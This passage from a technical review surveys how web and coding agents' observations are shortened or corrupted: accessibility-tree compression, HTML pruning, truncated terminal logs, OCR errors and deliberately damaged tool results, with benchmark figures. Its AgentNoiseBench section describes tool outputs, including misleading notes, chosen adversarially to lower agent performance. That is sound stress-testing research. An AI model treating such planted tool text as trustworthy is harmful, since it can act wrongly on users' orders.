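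Vardanyan rejects truncation by character count because it can cut necessary controls and keep repetitive text. His system has a small model read the full tree, choose the relevant ranges, and shorten long lists to about five items. In one comparison, this reduced the main model's input from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000 and lowered the total cost by 57%. The agent made 34% more tool calls because it sometimes had to request entries that the small model had removed. The comparison does not include success rates for different amounts of trimming.

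*FocusAgent* (2025) also uses a model to pick the lines to keep, but it trims even more. Its published examples include trees that lost 96% and 99% of their content. Under one variant of its instructions, the model must remove any line whose relevance is uncertain. Under Vardanyan's instructions, the small model must keep every interactive element, which seems safer when the agent's next action is hard to predict.

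Kwon and Lee's results suggest that the choice of what to remove can matter more than the amount. Their system divides the tree into regions such as a search form or a product card. The agent receives the full entries for the regions it judges relevant and a short statement of purpose for each of the others, and it can ask to see everything. They tested GPT-5.1 on 165 WebArena tasks with three kinds of input:

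| Input | Average length | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 5,410 tokens | 48.5% |
| Individual elements chosen by the model | 4,013 tokens | 46.1% |
| Chosen regions plus purposes of the rest | 3,814 tokens | 53.9% |

The two shortened inputs are almost equally long, but the agent solved 13 more tasks with regions than with individual elements. A one-line description such as "order history table" may be enough to tell the agent that the missing content exists. On the full WebArena set, GPT-5.1 requested a complete page at least once in 38.1% of tasks, so the content it had selected was often not enough.

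Removing duplicate text seems to do little harm. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that using fixed rules to delete redundant tree entries had a small and mixed effect on success across WebArena's sites for an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. A developer with a tight limit can therefore delete duplicates first and may not have to truncate at all.

### Reorganising the tree and marking open dialogs

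A11y-Compressor shortens the tree and repairs some of its faults at the same time. It uses fixed rules rather than a model, and it works in three stages:

1. It looks for an open dialog and lists its elements separately from the background.
2. It drops irrelevant and duplicate entries, shortens long paragraphs, and replaces each element's corner position and size with the position of its centre.
3. It sorts the remaining elements into labelled regions, such as the application launcher and the main content.

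Takeshita and colleagues tested it on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, and a limit of 15 steps. They gave the model two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. They also tested LineRetriever, a method in which a small model selects lines from the tree.

| Observation | Success | Tasks solved | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 25 | Not reported |
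| Plain tree | 15.6% | 56 | 100% |
| Lines chosen by LineRetriever | 15.1% | 54 | Shorter than the plain tree |
| Compressed tree | 20.7% | 74 | 22% of the plain tree |

The compressed tree stayed at or below roughly 3,500 tokens in every application. The model solved 18 more tasks with it than with the plain tree, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test unless the model solved more than 84 tasks with only one of the two trees. It would then have solved fewer than 23 tasks with both, which seems unlikely for the same model on the same tasks.

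Scoring the better of two attempts inflates all the success rates. A best-of-two score can be at most double the average single-attempt score, so the single-attempt rate is between 10% and 21% with the compressed tree and between 8% and 16% with the plain one. These ranges overlap, so the plain tree could be as good on a single attempt if its successes were much more repeatable, but nothing in the results suggests they were.

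It is harder to tell which repair helped, because no stage beat the plain tree when Takeshita and colleagues ran each one alone. Marking dialogs scored 13.4%, removing redundancy 15.6% and sorting into regions 13.4%. With dialog marking alone, the agent handled the dialogs but often failed in later steps. The full system gained nothing on the 93 tasks that involve several applications, where all four kinds of observation scored 10.8%.

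One recorded run shows how marking a dialog can help an agent respond to it. A privacy notice covered a flight booking page. With the screenshot, the agent recognised the notice but kept clicking beside its buttons until it ran out of steps. With the plain tree, it tried to use the booking form behind the notice. With the compressed tree, it first tried to close the notice, then switched on the required options and confirmed.

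The dialog detector relies on the same metadata that developers often leave out. When new elements appear on an unchanged screen, it scores them as a group and counts the group as a dialog if the total reaches 1 point. A role such as "dialog" or "menu" adds 2 points, buttons with names like "OK" or "Cancel" also add points, and each paragraph, image or generic block subtracts 0.5. A properly marked dialog with one paragraph and two unnamed buttons scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and counts as a dialog. The same dialog built from a generic block scores −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the agent gets no warning. On a first screen, the detector has no earlier tree to compare against, so it searches for English words such as "cookie" and "accept".

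Takeshita and colleagues wrote the rules after examining 145 screens from the kinds of applications that OSWorld uses. They kept these screens separate from the test tasks, but the rules may still work less well in other software. The low screenshot score may also not apply to stronger models. In OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of a different set of tasks from screenshots alone.

### Putting missing information back

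Some systems restore information that the tree lacks. When an image or link has no name, Region4Web adds the image's file address or the link's destination from the page's code. For example, an address ending in "/cart" is usually enough to identify a link that shows only a basket icon. The address doesn't help identify an image if its file name is a random string. The method also doesn't help with unnamed buttons or form fields, which normally have neither kind of address and are among the most common gaps in WebAIM's scans of home pages.

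Kwon and Lee did not test their agent without this repair, so its contribution is unknown. It was probably small in their experiments, because they chose WebArena partly for its consistently good accessibility trees. A test on badly labelled websites would be more informative.

Dihan and colleagues detect alerts while the agent is running and add each one to the tree as an entry, so the agent can read the message like any other text. They added the main components of WebOperator one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks, and success with GPT-4o rose from 47.7% to 60.0%. They did not test alert entries this way. Alert entries could only make a difference on tasks in which an alert appears, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

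Element numbers can change between snapshots, so Vardanyan adds the snapshot's number to each one. For example, 1:10 means element 10 in snapshot 1. If the page has changed since the agent read it, a click on 1:10 fails with an error instead of landing on whatever is now number 10.

Missing names and roles also weaken safety checks that depend on them. Vardanyan's software can block clicks on any element whose label includes "delete" or "refund" until someone confirms, but an unlabelled bin icon would not trigger the block. WebOperator checks before each click whether the action might change data permanently, but it treats only buttons as possible risks, so it would count a delete control built from generic blocks as harmless. It checks again after the click by looking at the type of request the browser sent to the server. This second check doesn't need the tree, but the record may already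 be gone by then. Dihan and colleagues report that about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. That figure measures false alarms and doesn't show how many destructive clicks the first check missed.

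## Web pages shortened before the agent reads them

An accessibility tree leaves out most of a page's code. A builder can give the agent the missing detail by passing on the HTML, but HTML is very long. Pages in WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for modern web pages in general. Some models now accept a million tokens, enough for even the longest of these pages, but most builders still shorten them.

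One reason to shorten pages is cost, because the agent reads a page at every step. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the electronics company NEC, tested agents on 330 WorkArena tasks. GPT-5.1 read about 56,700 tokens per step with HTML and 6,700 with the accessibility tree. Over 15 steps, that is about 850,000 tokens with HTML and 100,000 with the tree, which would cost $1.70 and $0.20 at the $2 per million tokens that *FocusAgent* assumes for its main models.

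The other reason is that irrelevant code can distract the model, but this depends on which model is reading:

| Model | Success with tree | Success with HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |

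Nearly all of GPT-5.1's gain came from tasks that involve filtering or sorting lists or reading charts. The HTML in this test also contained layout information, such as which element lies on top of another. With HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer clicks that hit an overlapping element instead of the target, while gpt-oss-20b more often tried to act on elements that did not exist. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used the layout information, but they did not rerun the tasks without it. Replacing HTML with even a well-made accessibility tree can therefore make a strong model perform worse.

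### Rules, similarity and language models

A rule-based program applies the same rules to every page, whatever the task. It may delete scripts and styling, keep only the elements that also appear in the accessibility tree, or cut the page off at a length limit, as tree truncation does. These programs finish in a fraction of a second, and the mildest, such as the rule for duplicate tree entries in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, barely change the agent's success rate.

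Retrieval methods rank a page's elements by their similarity to a query built from the task and the agent's previous actions. The program describes each element in a short text containing its tag, words and main attributes. BM25, a standard search formula, scores each element by the words its text shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Embedding methods instead turn both texts into vectors and compare their directions, so they can match "buy" with "purchase". The program then keeps the highest-ranked elements and usually some of their neighbours.

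Selecting page text by its similarity to the task can remove text the agent needs. If the task is to order a laptop, the button that completes the order may be labeled only "Submit". *FocusAgent* tested retrieval on WorkArena's accessibility trees with GPT-4.1, which solved 53.6% of the tasks with nearly complete trees. It solved 53.3% when BM25 removed 32% of the text and 45.8% when BM25 removed 56%. With embeddings, it solved 46 to 53% under the lighter cut and 42 to 45% under the heavier one.

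A language model can work out that a line such as "Submit" matters. FocusAgent's own method uses a smaller model to choose which lines to keep. It removed about 61% of the text, and the success rate ranged from 43.9% to 53.2% depending on which model chose the lines. The drawback is that a model still has to read the whole page.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this in Prune4Web. A model looks at a screenshot and names the next sub-task, such as "find the destination field". It then writes a list of keywords with weights, and an ordinary program uses them to score every element in the HTML:

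> score = Σ w · α · β

The sum runs over all matches between keywords and the element's attributes, where w is the keyword's weight, α is the quality of the match and β depends on where the match occurs. In a version the NEC group built later, α is 1.0 for an exact match and 0.6 for a single matching word, while β is 1.0 for visible text, 0.8 for labels and hints, and 0.5 for identifiers in the code. Suppose the keyword "destination" has weight 40. A text field with the hint "Destination" and the identifier "destination" scores 40 × 1.0 × 0.8 + 40 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 52. A paragraph reading "Popular destination deals" scores 40 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 24. A field with the hint "Where to?" and the identifier "q2" would score zero. The program passes the 20 highest-scoring elements to the agent.

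Zhang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy in choosing the right element from 46.8% to 88.28%. They supplied a correct sub-task and used saved pages, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would complete a whole task on a live site.

### The smallest removal that makes a task fail

Testing shortening methods on whole tasks is slow. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) needed 232 hours of computing to run 11 methods in 32 configurations on 33 WorkArena tasks for *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, a second NEC study from May. They therefore worked out in advance which parts of a page each task depends on, so that they could check a shortened page without running an agent.

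The HTML is split into units, each consisting of an element and one piece of information about it: its tag, its text or one of its attributes. A button with the text "Submit" and a "value" attribute gives three units. A failure set is any group of units whose removal, at one step of an otherwise successful run, makes the task fail. The minimal failure set is the smallest such group.

Finding it exactly would mean testing every possible group of units on a page, which is impossible. Enomoto and colleagues approximated it in three stages:

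1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 attempted the tasks and listed, at each step, the units relevant to their action. The researchers kept only the successful runs.
2. For a sample of steps, software restored the page, removed all the listed units and let the agent continue. If the task failed in two separate runs, the listed units, six or seven on average, became candidates.
3. An algorithm from software testing called delta debugging narrowed the candidates down. Programmers use it to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash.

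Here is an invented example of the third stage. An agent has to check out from a shop's basket page, which has one "Checkout" button at the top and another at the bottom. The agent lists four units: the heading (A), the text of the top button (B), the text of the bottom button (C) and the total price (D). It fails when all four are missing. The algorithm splits the candidates into halves and tests each half, then moves to smaller pieces:

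| Test | Units removed | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | Succeeds with the top button | – |
| 2 | A, B | Succeeds with the bottom button | Try smaller pieces |
| 3 | B, C, D | Fails | A is irrelevant |
| 4 | C, D | Succeeds, as in test 1 | – |
| 5 | B, D | Succeeds | – |
| 6 | B, C | Fails | D is irrelevant |
| 7 | C | Succeeds | – |
| 8 | B | Succeeds | Stop with B and C |

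The minimal failure set contains the two button texts. The algorithm guarantees only that taking any single unit out of the set makes the task succeed again, so a smaller failure set may exist elsewhere on the page.

A full run for every test on WorkArena would have taken too long, so Enomoto and colleagues counted a test as a failure if the agent repeated the wrong action that had ruined the task in stage 2. A different mistake counted as a success, which could leave some sets larger than necessary. They didn't need this shortcut on WebLinx, the other benchmark, because it consists of recorded steps from ordinary websites and scores one action at a time.

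The procedure produced 59 sets on WorkArena, averaging 1.93 units each, and 42 on WebLinx, averaging 1.50. Most sets consist of a single element (80% on WorkArena and 71% on WebLinx). At such a step, a shortening method can remove thousands of other elements without harm but ruin the task by removing that one.

Many steps are less fragile. Only 81 of the 321 sampled steps on WorkArena, and 44 of 129 on WebLinx, reached the third stage. At most of the others, the agent could apparently do without everything it had listed, perhaps because the page offered another way to proceed. Some steps may also not have reached that stage because the software could not restore the page exactly.

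### Coverage as a substitute for running the agent

Coverage is the share of cases in which a shortened page keeps the whole minimal failure set:

> coverage = cases where the shortened page contains the whole set / all cases

Computing it needs neither a model to act as the agent nor a live website. The same 32 configurations took 48 minutes on WorkArena instead of 232 hours.

For a single page, coverage is too strict whenever a set has more than one member. In the basket example, a method that keeps the top button and cuts the bottom one fails to cover the set, although the agent can still check out. Coverage can also be too lenient, as when a method keeps both buttons but cuts a box for accepting the shop's terms, without which the order fails. That box is a separate failure set, but the procedure returns only one set per step, so coverage can miss the error.

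Enomoto and colleagues use coverage to rank methods instead of predicting their success rates, and it ranks them well. On WorkArena, the rank correlation between coverage and success across the 32 configurations was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Methods that keep more of the page tend to score higher on both measures, but the correlation was still 0.87 after the researchers adjusted for this. With failure sets from separate runs, the correlation was 0.82 on WorkArena and 0.77 on WebLinx.

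Enomoto and colleagues checked whether 59 and 42 cases are enough by repeating the ranking with random subsets. They got correlations above 0.7 with only four cases on WorkArena and about ten on WebLinx. A few cases are enough to tell these configurations apart because they range from keeping ten selected elements to keeping the full HTML. Choosing between two similar methods is harder. If a method covers 47 of the 59 sets, its coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 88%. The cases are also not fully independent, because they come from three models attempting the same 33 tasks.

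The cases come only from runs in which a model succeeded with the full HTML, and only from steps where removing a few units caused failure. Coverage therefore describes how a method performs at the fragile steps of solvable tasks. When Enomoto and colleagues widened the list of candidates beyond the units that the agents had named, they got 94 sets, but the correlation with success fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

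### Different content matters on different sites

To find out what the sets contained, Enomoto and colleagues deleted one type of content at a time from the full pages and measured how much coverage fell.

| Type of content deleted | WorkArena | WebLinx |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 30.5 points | 59.5 points |
| "value" (a field's content) | 22.0 points | 7.1 points |
| "id" (an element's identifier in the code) | 16.9 points | Below the top five attributes |
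| "class" (the group an element belongs to, often for styling) | 10.2 points | 7.1 points |
| "href" (a link's destination) | Below the top five attributes | 16.7 points |

Text was part of the set in 25 of the 42 WebLinx cases but only 18 of the 59 WorkArena cases. WorkArena's ServiceNow pages are mostly forms, where an agent has to know what a field already contains. This difference probably explains why BM25, which matches words, did about as well as embeddings on WebLinx but worse on WorkArena. It also means a developer can't safely apply a shortening rule from one kind of site to another.

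Enomoto and colleagues therefore trained a separate pruning program for each benchmark. They started with a simple program that kept every interactive element, every element sharing a word with the task, and the elements that contained them. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the program. Each version earned a point for every training case in which it kept the whole failure set and stayed within a size limit, such as 20% of the page's characters. The resulting WorkArena program also keeps elements the agent has already used, and it deletes all attributes except those on a fixed list. The list includes "value" and "id" but leaves out "class", which belonged to the failure set in six of the 59 test cases.

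The agent ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open model. With the 20% limit, it kept 84% of its full-HTML success rate on WorkArena and 89% on WebLinx. Its time per step on WorkArena fell from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. In the April study, most open models did better with a tree than with HTML, so full HTML may be a weak baseline for such models.

The 84% also refers to whole tasks, while the 89% refers to single actions. With 33 tasks and two runs of each, the 16% lost on whole tasks is at most about ten runs. If the agent doesn't recover from errors, an 11% relative loss per action grows to 44% over five actions. The WorkArena program trained on the same 33 types of task with different details, so its result doesn't show how it would handle a new type.

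When pages were heavily shortened, selection by a language model kept more of the critical content than retrieval did, but it was slow. FocusAgent's method took 106 seconds per WorkArena page, longer than an entire step with the full page. Prune4Web took 28 seconds, and the trained program took 0.1. The comparison puts FocusAgent at a disadvantage, however, because Enomoto and colleagues had a very large model select from the full HTML, whereas the original method uses a small model on the much shorter accessibility tree.

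### Success against the amount kept

Enomoto and colleagues also included random selection as a baseline. It did far worse than the other methods when little of the page remained, and it came close to them when most of it did. Simple probability predicts this. If a method keeps a random share q of the units on a page, a failure set with m members survives with probability

> P(set survives) = qᵐ

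If elements are chosen at random, keeping 20% of the page preserves a single element the agent needs 20% of the time, and both elements of a needed pair 4% of the time. Keeping 80% raises these figures to 80% and 64%. The real figures were probably higher, because the software also kept neighbours of the selected elements. Careful selection matters most when a builder wants to discard most of the page.

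A second study gives actual success rates along such a curve. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, describe D2Snap, an algorithm that shrinks a page's HTML much as software shrinks an image. It doesn't take the task into account. Three parameters between 0 and 1 control how much it removes, with 1 removing the most:

- The element parameter is the share of the page's nesting levels to remove. The algorithm deletes a container and moves its contents up one level, spreading the deletions evenly over the page. At 0.9, a page 20 levels deep shrinks to about two. Buttons, links and fields always stay, and headings and other text formatting become Markdown, a plain-text notation.
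- The attribute parameter is a threshold. GPT-4o had scored each HTML attribute for its importance to the interface, and the algorithm deletes attributes that score below the threshold.
- The text parameter is the share of sentences to delete from each block of text. The algorithm removes the sentences that have least in common with the others and always keeps at least one. At 0.6, a five-sentence paragraph keeps two.

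One of the paper's examples is a pizza menu in which each pizza has a name, a short description and an "Add" button. At the researchers' reference setting (0.9 for elements, 0.3 for attributes and 0.6 for text), the page shrinks to 46% of its size. The boxes around each pizza and the second sentence of each description disappear. Both "Add" buttons remain but are identical, so the agent has to use the order of the text to tell which pizza each belongs to.

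The test used 52 page snapshots from 18 tasks on real websites. In each single-step test, GPT-4o had to name the elements to click or fill in. It ran three times on each snapshot in each format, and the majority result counted. The table shows the settings with equal values for all three parameters, the reference setting, and a Markdown version that keeps every sentence but drops nesting and attributes.

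| Setting | Share of raw size | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 100% | 42.3% | 29.9–55.8% |
| All 0.1 | 28% | 69.2% | 55.7–80.1% |
| All 0.3 | 24% | 71.2% | 57.7–81.7% |
| All 0.6 | 20% | 73.1% | 59.7–83.2% |
| Reference (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) | 19% | 73.1% | 59.7–83.2% |
| All 0.9 | 11% | 57.7% | 44.2–70.1% |
| Markdown, all sentences | 6% | 46.2% | 33.3–59.5% |
| All 1.0 | 6% | 42.3% | 29.9–55.8% |

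Performance varies by only one or two snapshots between 28% and 19% of the raw page size, then drops much more. Flattening the page to text lowered performance by 27 to 31 points compared with the reference setting, and both differences were significant in paired tests (p = 0.002 or lower).

Raw HTML scored low mostly because many pages were too long. GPT-4o accepts 128,000 tokens, and 22 of the 52 raw pages (42%) exceeded that limit. GPT-4o succeeded on 22 pages in total, so if it failed on every page that was too long, it solved 22 of the 30 that fitted. That is 73%, the same as the reference setting achieved on all 52. Shortening made the long pages readable, but these figures don't show that it made the others easier. A model with a million-token window would probably gain less from shortening.

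Schiepanski and Piël also compared the reference setting with set-of-marks, which scored 67.3%, or 61.5% with only the text list of elements. The reference setting's 5.8-point lead over the 67.3% score has a 95% interval from −13.6 to +26.0, so either format could be better. They chose the reference setting after seeing the results, picking the one with the shortest pages from four that tied for the highest score, so its 73% is probably slightly too high.

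### Which losses matter

Schiepanski and Piël tested deleting more nesting, sentences or attributes by raising one parameter at a time from 0.3 to 0.9 while keeping the others at 0.3. Deleting more nesting made the pages 18% smaller and raised success from 71% to 73%. Deleting more sentences made them only 2% smaller, since most text on a web page consists of single sentences or labels, and left success unchanged. Deleting more attributes made them 53% smaller and lowered success to 67%.

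That last drop is only two snapshots, but the other settings follow the same pattern. The four settings with an attribute threshold of 0.9 scored 56% to 67%, and the nine with a threshold of 0.6 or less scored 67% to 73%. At 0.9, "class" and "id" are gone and link destinations are almost the only attributes left.

Part of this loss may come from how the agent had to answer. GPT-4o named each element with a CSS selector, a short expression that picks out an element by its identifier, class or position. Without identifiers and classes, it had to count positions, for instance to find the seventh button on the page. Agents that refer to elements by number, such as those in the NEC study, don't have this problem. But "id" and "class" still appeared in the NEC agents' failure sets, so these attributes also help agents recognise what an element is.

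GPT-4o's attribute scores show the danger of a general-purpose ranking. The model gave "value" a score of 0.43, so a threshold of 0.6 deletes it, but "value" was the most important attribute on WorkArena and belonged to the failure set in 13 of 59 cases. D2Snap's flat curve might start to fall much earlier on a site full of forms.

Both studies only delete content, so their results don't show what an agent does with text that is present but wrong. In HTML, however, a deletion can make the remaining content false. A ticked checkbox has the attribute "checked", and an unticked one doesn't. GPT-4o scored "checked" at 0.36, so D2Snap at 0.6 removes it and makes every ticked box look unticked. An agent that has to switch an option on might then click a box that is already ticked and switch it off. A field that loses its "value" looks empty, and a dropdown that loses "selected" seems to be on its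 first option.

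## Truncated and garbled text from terminals, scanned documents and tools

Coding agents mostly read text that other programs print. The agent's software may shorten that text, leave clutter in it or decode it wrongly before the model receives it. Methods that shorten HTML are designed to keep what the agent needs, but a length limit on terminal output usually cuts text by position, regardless of content.

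### From the command to the model

Here is an invented log from a small test run:

```
 1  Running 5 tests
 2  test_login ... ok
 3  test_basket ... ok
 4  test_invoice ... FAILED
 5    KeyError: no 'vat_rate' in config/eu.json
 6  test_refund ... ok
 7  test_search ... ok
 8  Warning: 3 calls use an outdated function
 9  Coverage: 81% of lines
10  4 passed, 1 failed (test_invoice)
```

Suppose the software keeps only the first three lines and the last three. The agent learns from line 10 that the invoice test failed, but line 5, the only one that names the error, is gone. The agent may well start rewriting the invoice code, which has no fault, instead of adding the missing setting to a configuration file. Running the test again produces a log with the same gap.

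Keeping the last six lines would have preserved line 5. That rule fails on compiler output, where the first error often causes all the later ones. No fixed rule about position works for every program, so the agent needs a way to retrieve the missing text.

Progress bars can use up the limit before anything important appears. A program advances the bar by returning the cursor to the start of the line and printing the whole line again. A person sees one line change, but the captured output contains every version. An installer that redraws an 80-character bar 100 times for each of five downloads produces 40,000 characters of output.

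Colour codes do less harm. A program that prints a word in red puts a code before and after it, each starting with an invisible escape character. If the agent's software deletes only the escape characters, the word arrives as "[31mFAILED[0m". A model can still read that, but a search for lines that begin with "FAILED" no longer finds it.

Decoding text with the wrong encoding changes its characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the letter "ü" takes two bytes. Software that assumes an older Western European encoding turns each byte into a separate character, so "Müller" becomes "MÃ¼ller". An agent that searches for a customer under the garbled name finds no match. This damage is reversible because the bytes are still there, but some software replaces every byte it can't decode with a question-mark symbol, which loses the original letter.

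### Truncation in recorded coding runs

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with two open models. The median tool output was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the combination of agent and model, and the largest ran from about 13,000 to 33,000. SWE-agent's default output limit is 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, so it rarely takes effect. The outputs are short because the agent's tools return one region of a file or a list of search hits instead of everything.

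A notice that text had been cut appeared in only 518 of 56,164 outputs (0.92%), but 367 of the 600 runs (61%) had at least one, because a run contains about 94 outputs on average.

In 468 cases, the truncation notice included advice on getting the missing part, such as searching the file for a particular word. The agent's next action was a narrower request in 76.9% of these cases, and only one agent ended its run. In the other 50 cases, the notice only marked the cut, and 44.0% of the agents narrowed their request. No agent in either group repeated the same command.

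The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 cases in the smaller group. But the two kinds of notice weren't randomly assigned, and they may have come from different tools, in situations where a narrower request was more or less useful. The records also don't show whether the agents found what they were missing. The collection leaves out runs that reached their step limit, so it would not include an agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of steps.

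### Output limits and tasks solved

The 2024 SWE-agent paper compared file viewers of different sizes. An agent that saw 100 lines at a time solved more tasks than one that saw 30 lines or the whole file. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the best size may have changed too.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) tested the effect of the truncation limit by lowering it in deepagents, a software framework for agents, from the default of 100,000 bytes to 30,000. It ran 12 repository tasks once each in two configurations. An earlier version of the paper concluded that truncation did not cause the cost differences under study, but the current version calls the test inconclusive. The researchers saved only a preview of up to 2,000 characters from each output, so they can't tell whether any output reached the limit. Twelve tasks would also have been too few to detect anything but a very large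 change in success.

More evidence exists on hiding older outputs, which is a milder intervention because the agent has already read them in full. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this with a coding agent called Yuj. Once the conversation fills half of the model's context window, Yuj shortens older tool results to their beginning and end. The four newest results stay complete, and the length limit for the others halves as their age doubles. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The comparison version kept every result in full and stopped when the window was full, even if the agent had not finished.

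The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. The agent used Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

| Benchmark and window size | Tasks | Solved with full results | Solved with older results shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 20,480 tokens | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| Verified, 43,008 tokens | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| Verified, 262,144 tokens | 169 | 102 | 101 |
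| Pro, 49,152 tokens | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| Pro, 262,144 tokens | 316 | 101 | 99 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks succeeded only with shortening and five only without it. Three other open models also solved more tasks with shortening in that window. At 43,008 tokens, 20 tasks succeeded only with shortening and nine only without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The large gains come from comparing runs that had a shortened history with runs that had to stop. In the smallest window on Verified, the runs with a shortened history took about twice as many turns (6,517 against 3,280) because they could continue. Yuj also warned the agent when it repeated a failing command and corrected some predictable command errors, and Lewis did not test these two measures and the shortening separately.

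Little was hidden in the large window, so the equal scores there don't show that hiding old results is harmless. Shortening would start only at about 131,000 tokens, and the agent received 7% fewer tokens per turn than the comparison version. To measure the harm, a test would have to shorten results while the window still had plenty of room.

Kumar cites a more direct comparison from AgentDiet, a method that uses a language model to condense past outputs. Deleting the outputs gave a pass rate of 58%, compared with 60% for the best condensing model, at almost the same cost. The two-point gap could be chance, and its small size suggests that much of the old output was no longer necessary.

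A tight limit on output can also fail to save money. In Kumar's data, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in a run's cost and average output size only 4%, since the software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Some of that relationship is automatic, because total cost is a sum over turns. Still, each extra request an agent makes to recover a missing line adds the cost of processing everything before it again.

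These coding studies all shorten correct text rather than garble it, so they don't estimate how much decoding errors, stray colour codes or endless progress bars reduce agents' success.

### One wrong digit in a scanned document

OCR software makes a different kind of error, in which the text usually has the right length and looks complete. The standard measure is the character error rate, which compares the output's characters with the true text, much as RealGUINoise's action difference rate compares an agent's steps with those of a clean run.

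At a character error rate of 1%, a letter of 1,000 characters contains about ten errors. People and models will have little trouble reading it, because the surrounding letters and words largely determine each character. For example, "The del1very arrived on Tuesdoy" has only one sensible reading.

An identifier has no such redundancy. If OCR turns order number 4821307 into 4827307, nothing about the result looks wrong. If the character error rate is c and errors are independent, an identifier of n characters is read correctly with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. The same formula gives the probability of completing a task of n steps without error recovery, with c as the error rate per step.

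| Identifier | Characters | Intact at 1% errors | Intact at 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| German bank account number (IBAN) | 22 | 80% | 98% |
| Full identifier of a code version in Git | 40 | 67% | 96% |

If each digit in a scan has an independent 1% chance of being misread, an agent that copies 30 ten-digit order numbers has about a 5% chance of getting all of them right. Real errors cluster in smudged or badly lit passages, so a fully correct page is more likely than this, but bad pages have more errors.

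The effect of misreading an order number depends on how many of the possible numbers the shop has issued. If it has issued only a few of the possible seven-digit numbers, a misread one will normally return "not found", which gives the agent a reason to look again. If it has issued 60% of them, the misread number will belong to someone else's order about 60% of the time. An agent asked to cancel the order would then cancel the wrong one and receive a normal confirmation.

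Some identifiers, such as payment card numbers and IBANs, contain check digits calculated from the rest of the number. An agent's software can use these to detect any single wrong digit before the agent acts. Prices, dates and quantities have no check digits, though an agent can sometimes check prices and quantities against a total elsewhere in the document.

The character error rate alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do. A 1% error rate can leave an agent's work unharmed if the errors fall in the prose, but ruin it if they fall in the account number. A useful test of OCR with agents would count errors in the fields the task depends on and report how the success rate varies with that count.

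### Damaged results from tools

A database or booking service can return a false value with no scanner involved. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, damaged the text that tools return to customer-service and search agents and tested 24 models. One of their examples is a flight reservation in economy class with one bag:

- The incomplete version omits the cabin class and the number of paid bags.
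- The version with wrong values shows first class and three bags.
- The misleading version adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra baggage without fees.
- The padded version adds irrelevant fields such as log numbers.
- The failed version returns only an error message.

A model generated the noise, and the researchers revised its instructions to reduce the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The noise imitates accidents but was selected much as an attacker would select it, so ordinary accidents would probably lower scores less.

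The losses are still large. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 81% to 61% on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49% to 37% on search questions. The table averages the published success rates of 16 models in four of the settings.

| Setting | Clean | Incomplete | Wrong values | Misleading | Padded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 72% | 55% | 71% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
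| Retail | 72% | 39% | 48% | 52% | 65% | 32% |
| Food delivery | 48% | 43% | 42% | 46% | 46% | 21% |
| In-store services | 55% | 29% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 38% |

Wang and colleagues describe incomplete results as comparatively mild in their main text but among the most damaging in their appendix. The numbers for these four settings support the appendix. Incomplete results caused the largest loss in two settings and the second largest in retail. They were mild on HotpotQA, a set of search questions, where they lowered the models' scores by about two points on average, compared with about six for wrong values. A search agent can often find the missing fact in another article, but a customer's order may exist in only one record.

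Several of the published numbers look unreliable. The padded in-store score equals the clean score for all 16 models, which is very unlikely to be a real result. Two models have identical rows in the same table, and three have identical rows in another. The clean airline scores all fit 12 tasks with four runs each, but none of the wrong-value scores does, so the apparent lack of harm from wrong values on the airline tasks may be an error. These problems don't undermine the broad finding that damaged tool results hurt agents' performance, but they make the exact ranking of the five types of damage unreliable.

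For most models, noise in the middle of a run hurt performance more than noise at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that by the middle of a task an agent has settled on a plan and takes in new information less cautiously. In most settings, models that reason at length before acting were no more robust than the others. Their recorded reasoning often contained an explanation built around the noise, as if it were an important clue.

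### Where the text is wrong and how

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, separated the place of an error from its kind. They altered one of four texts that an agent receives:

- the user's request;
- the procedure to follow;
- the context carried over from earlier conversation;
- the tool contract, which describes the available tools and how to call them.

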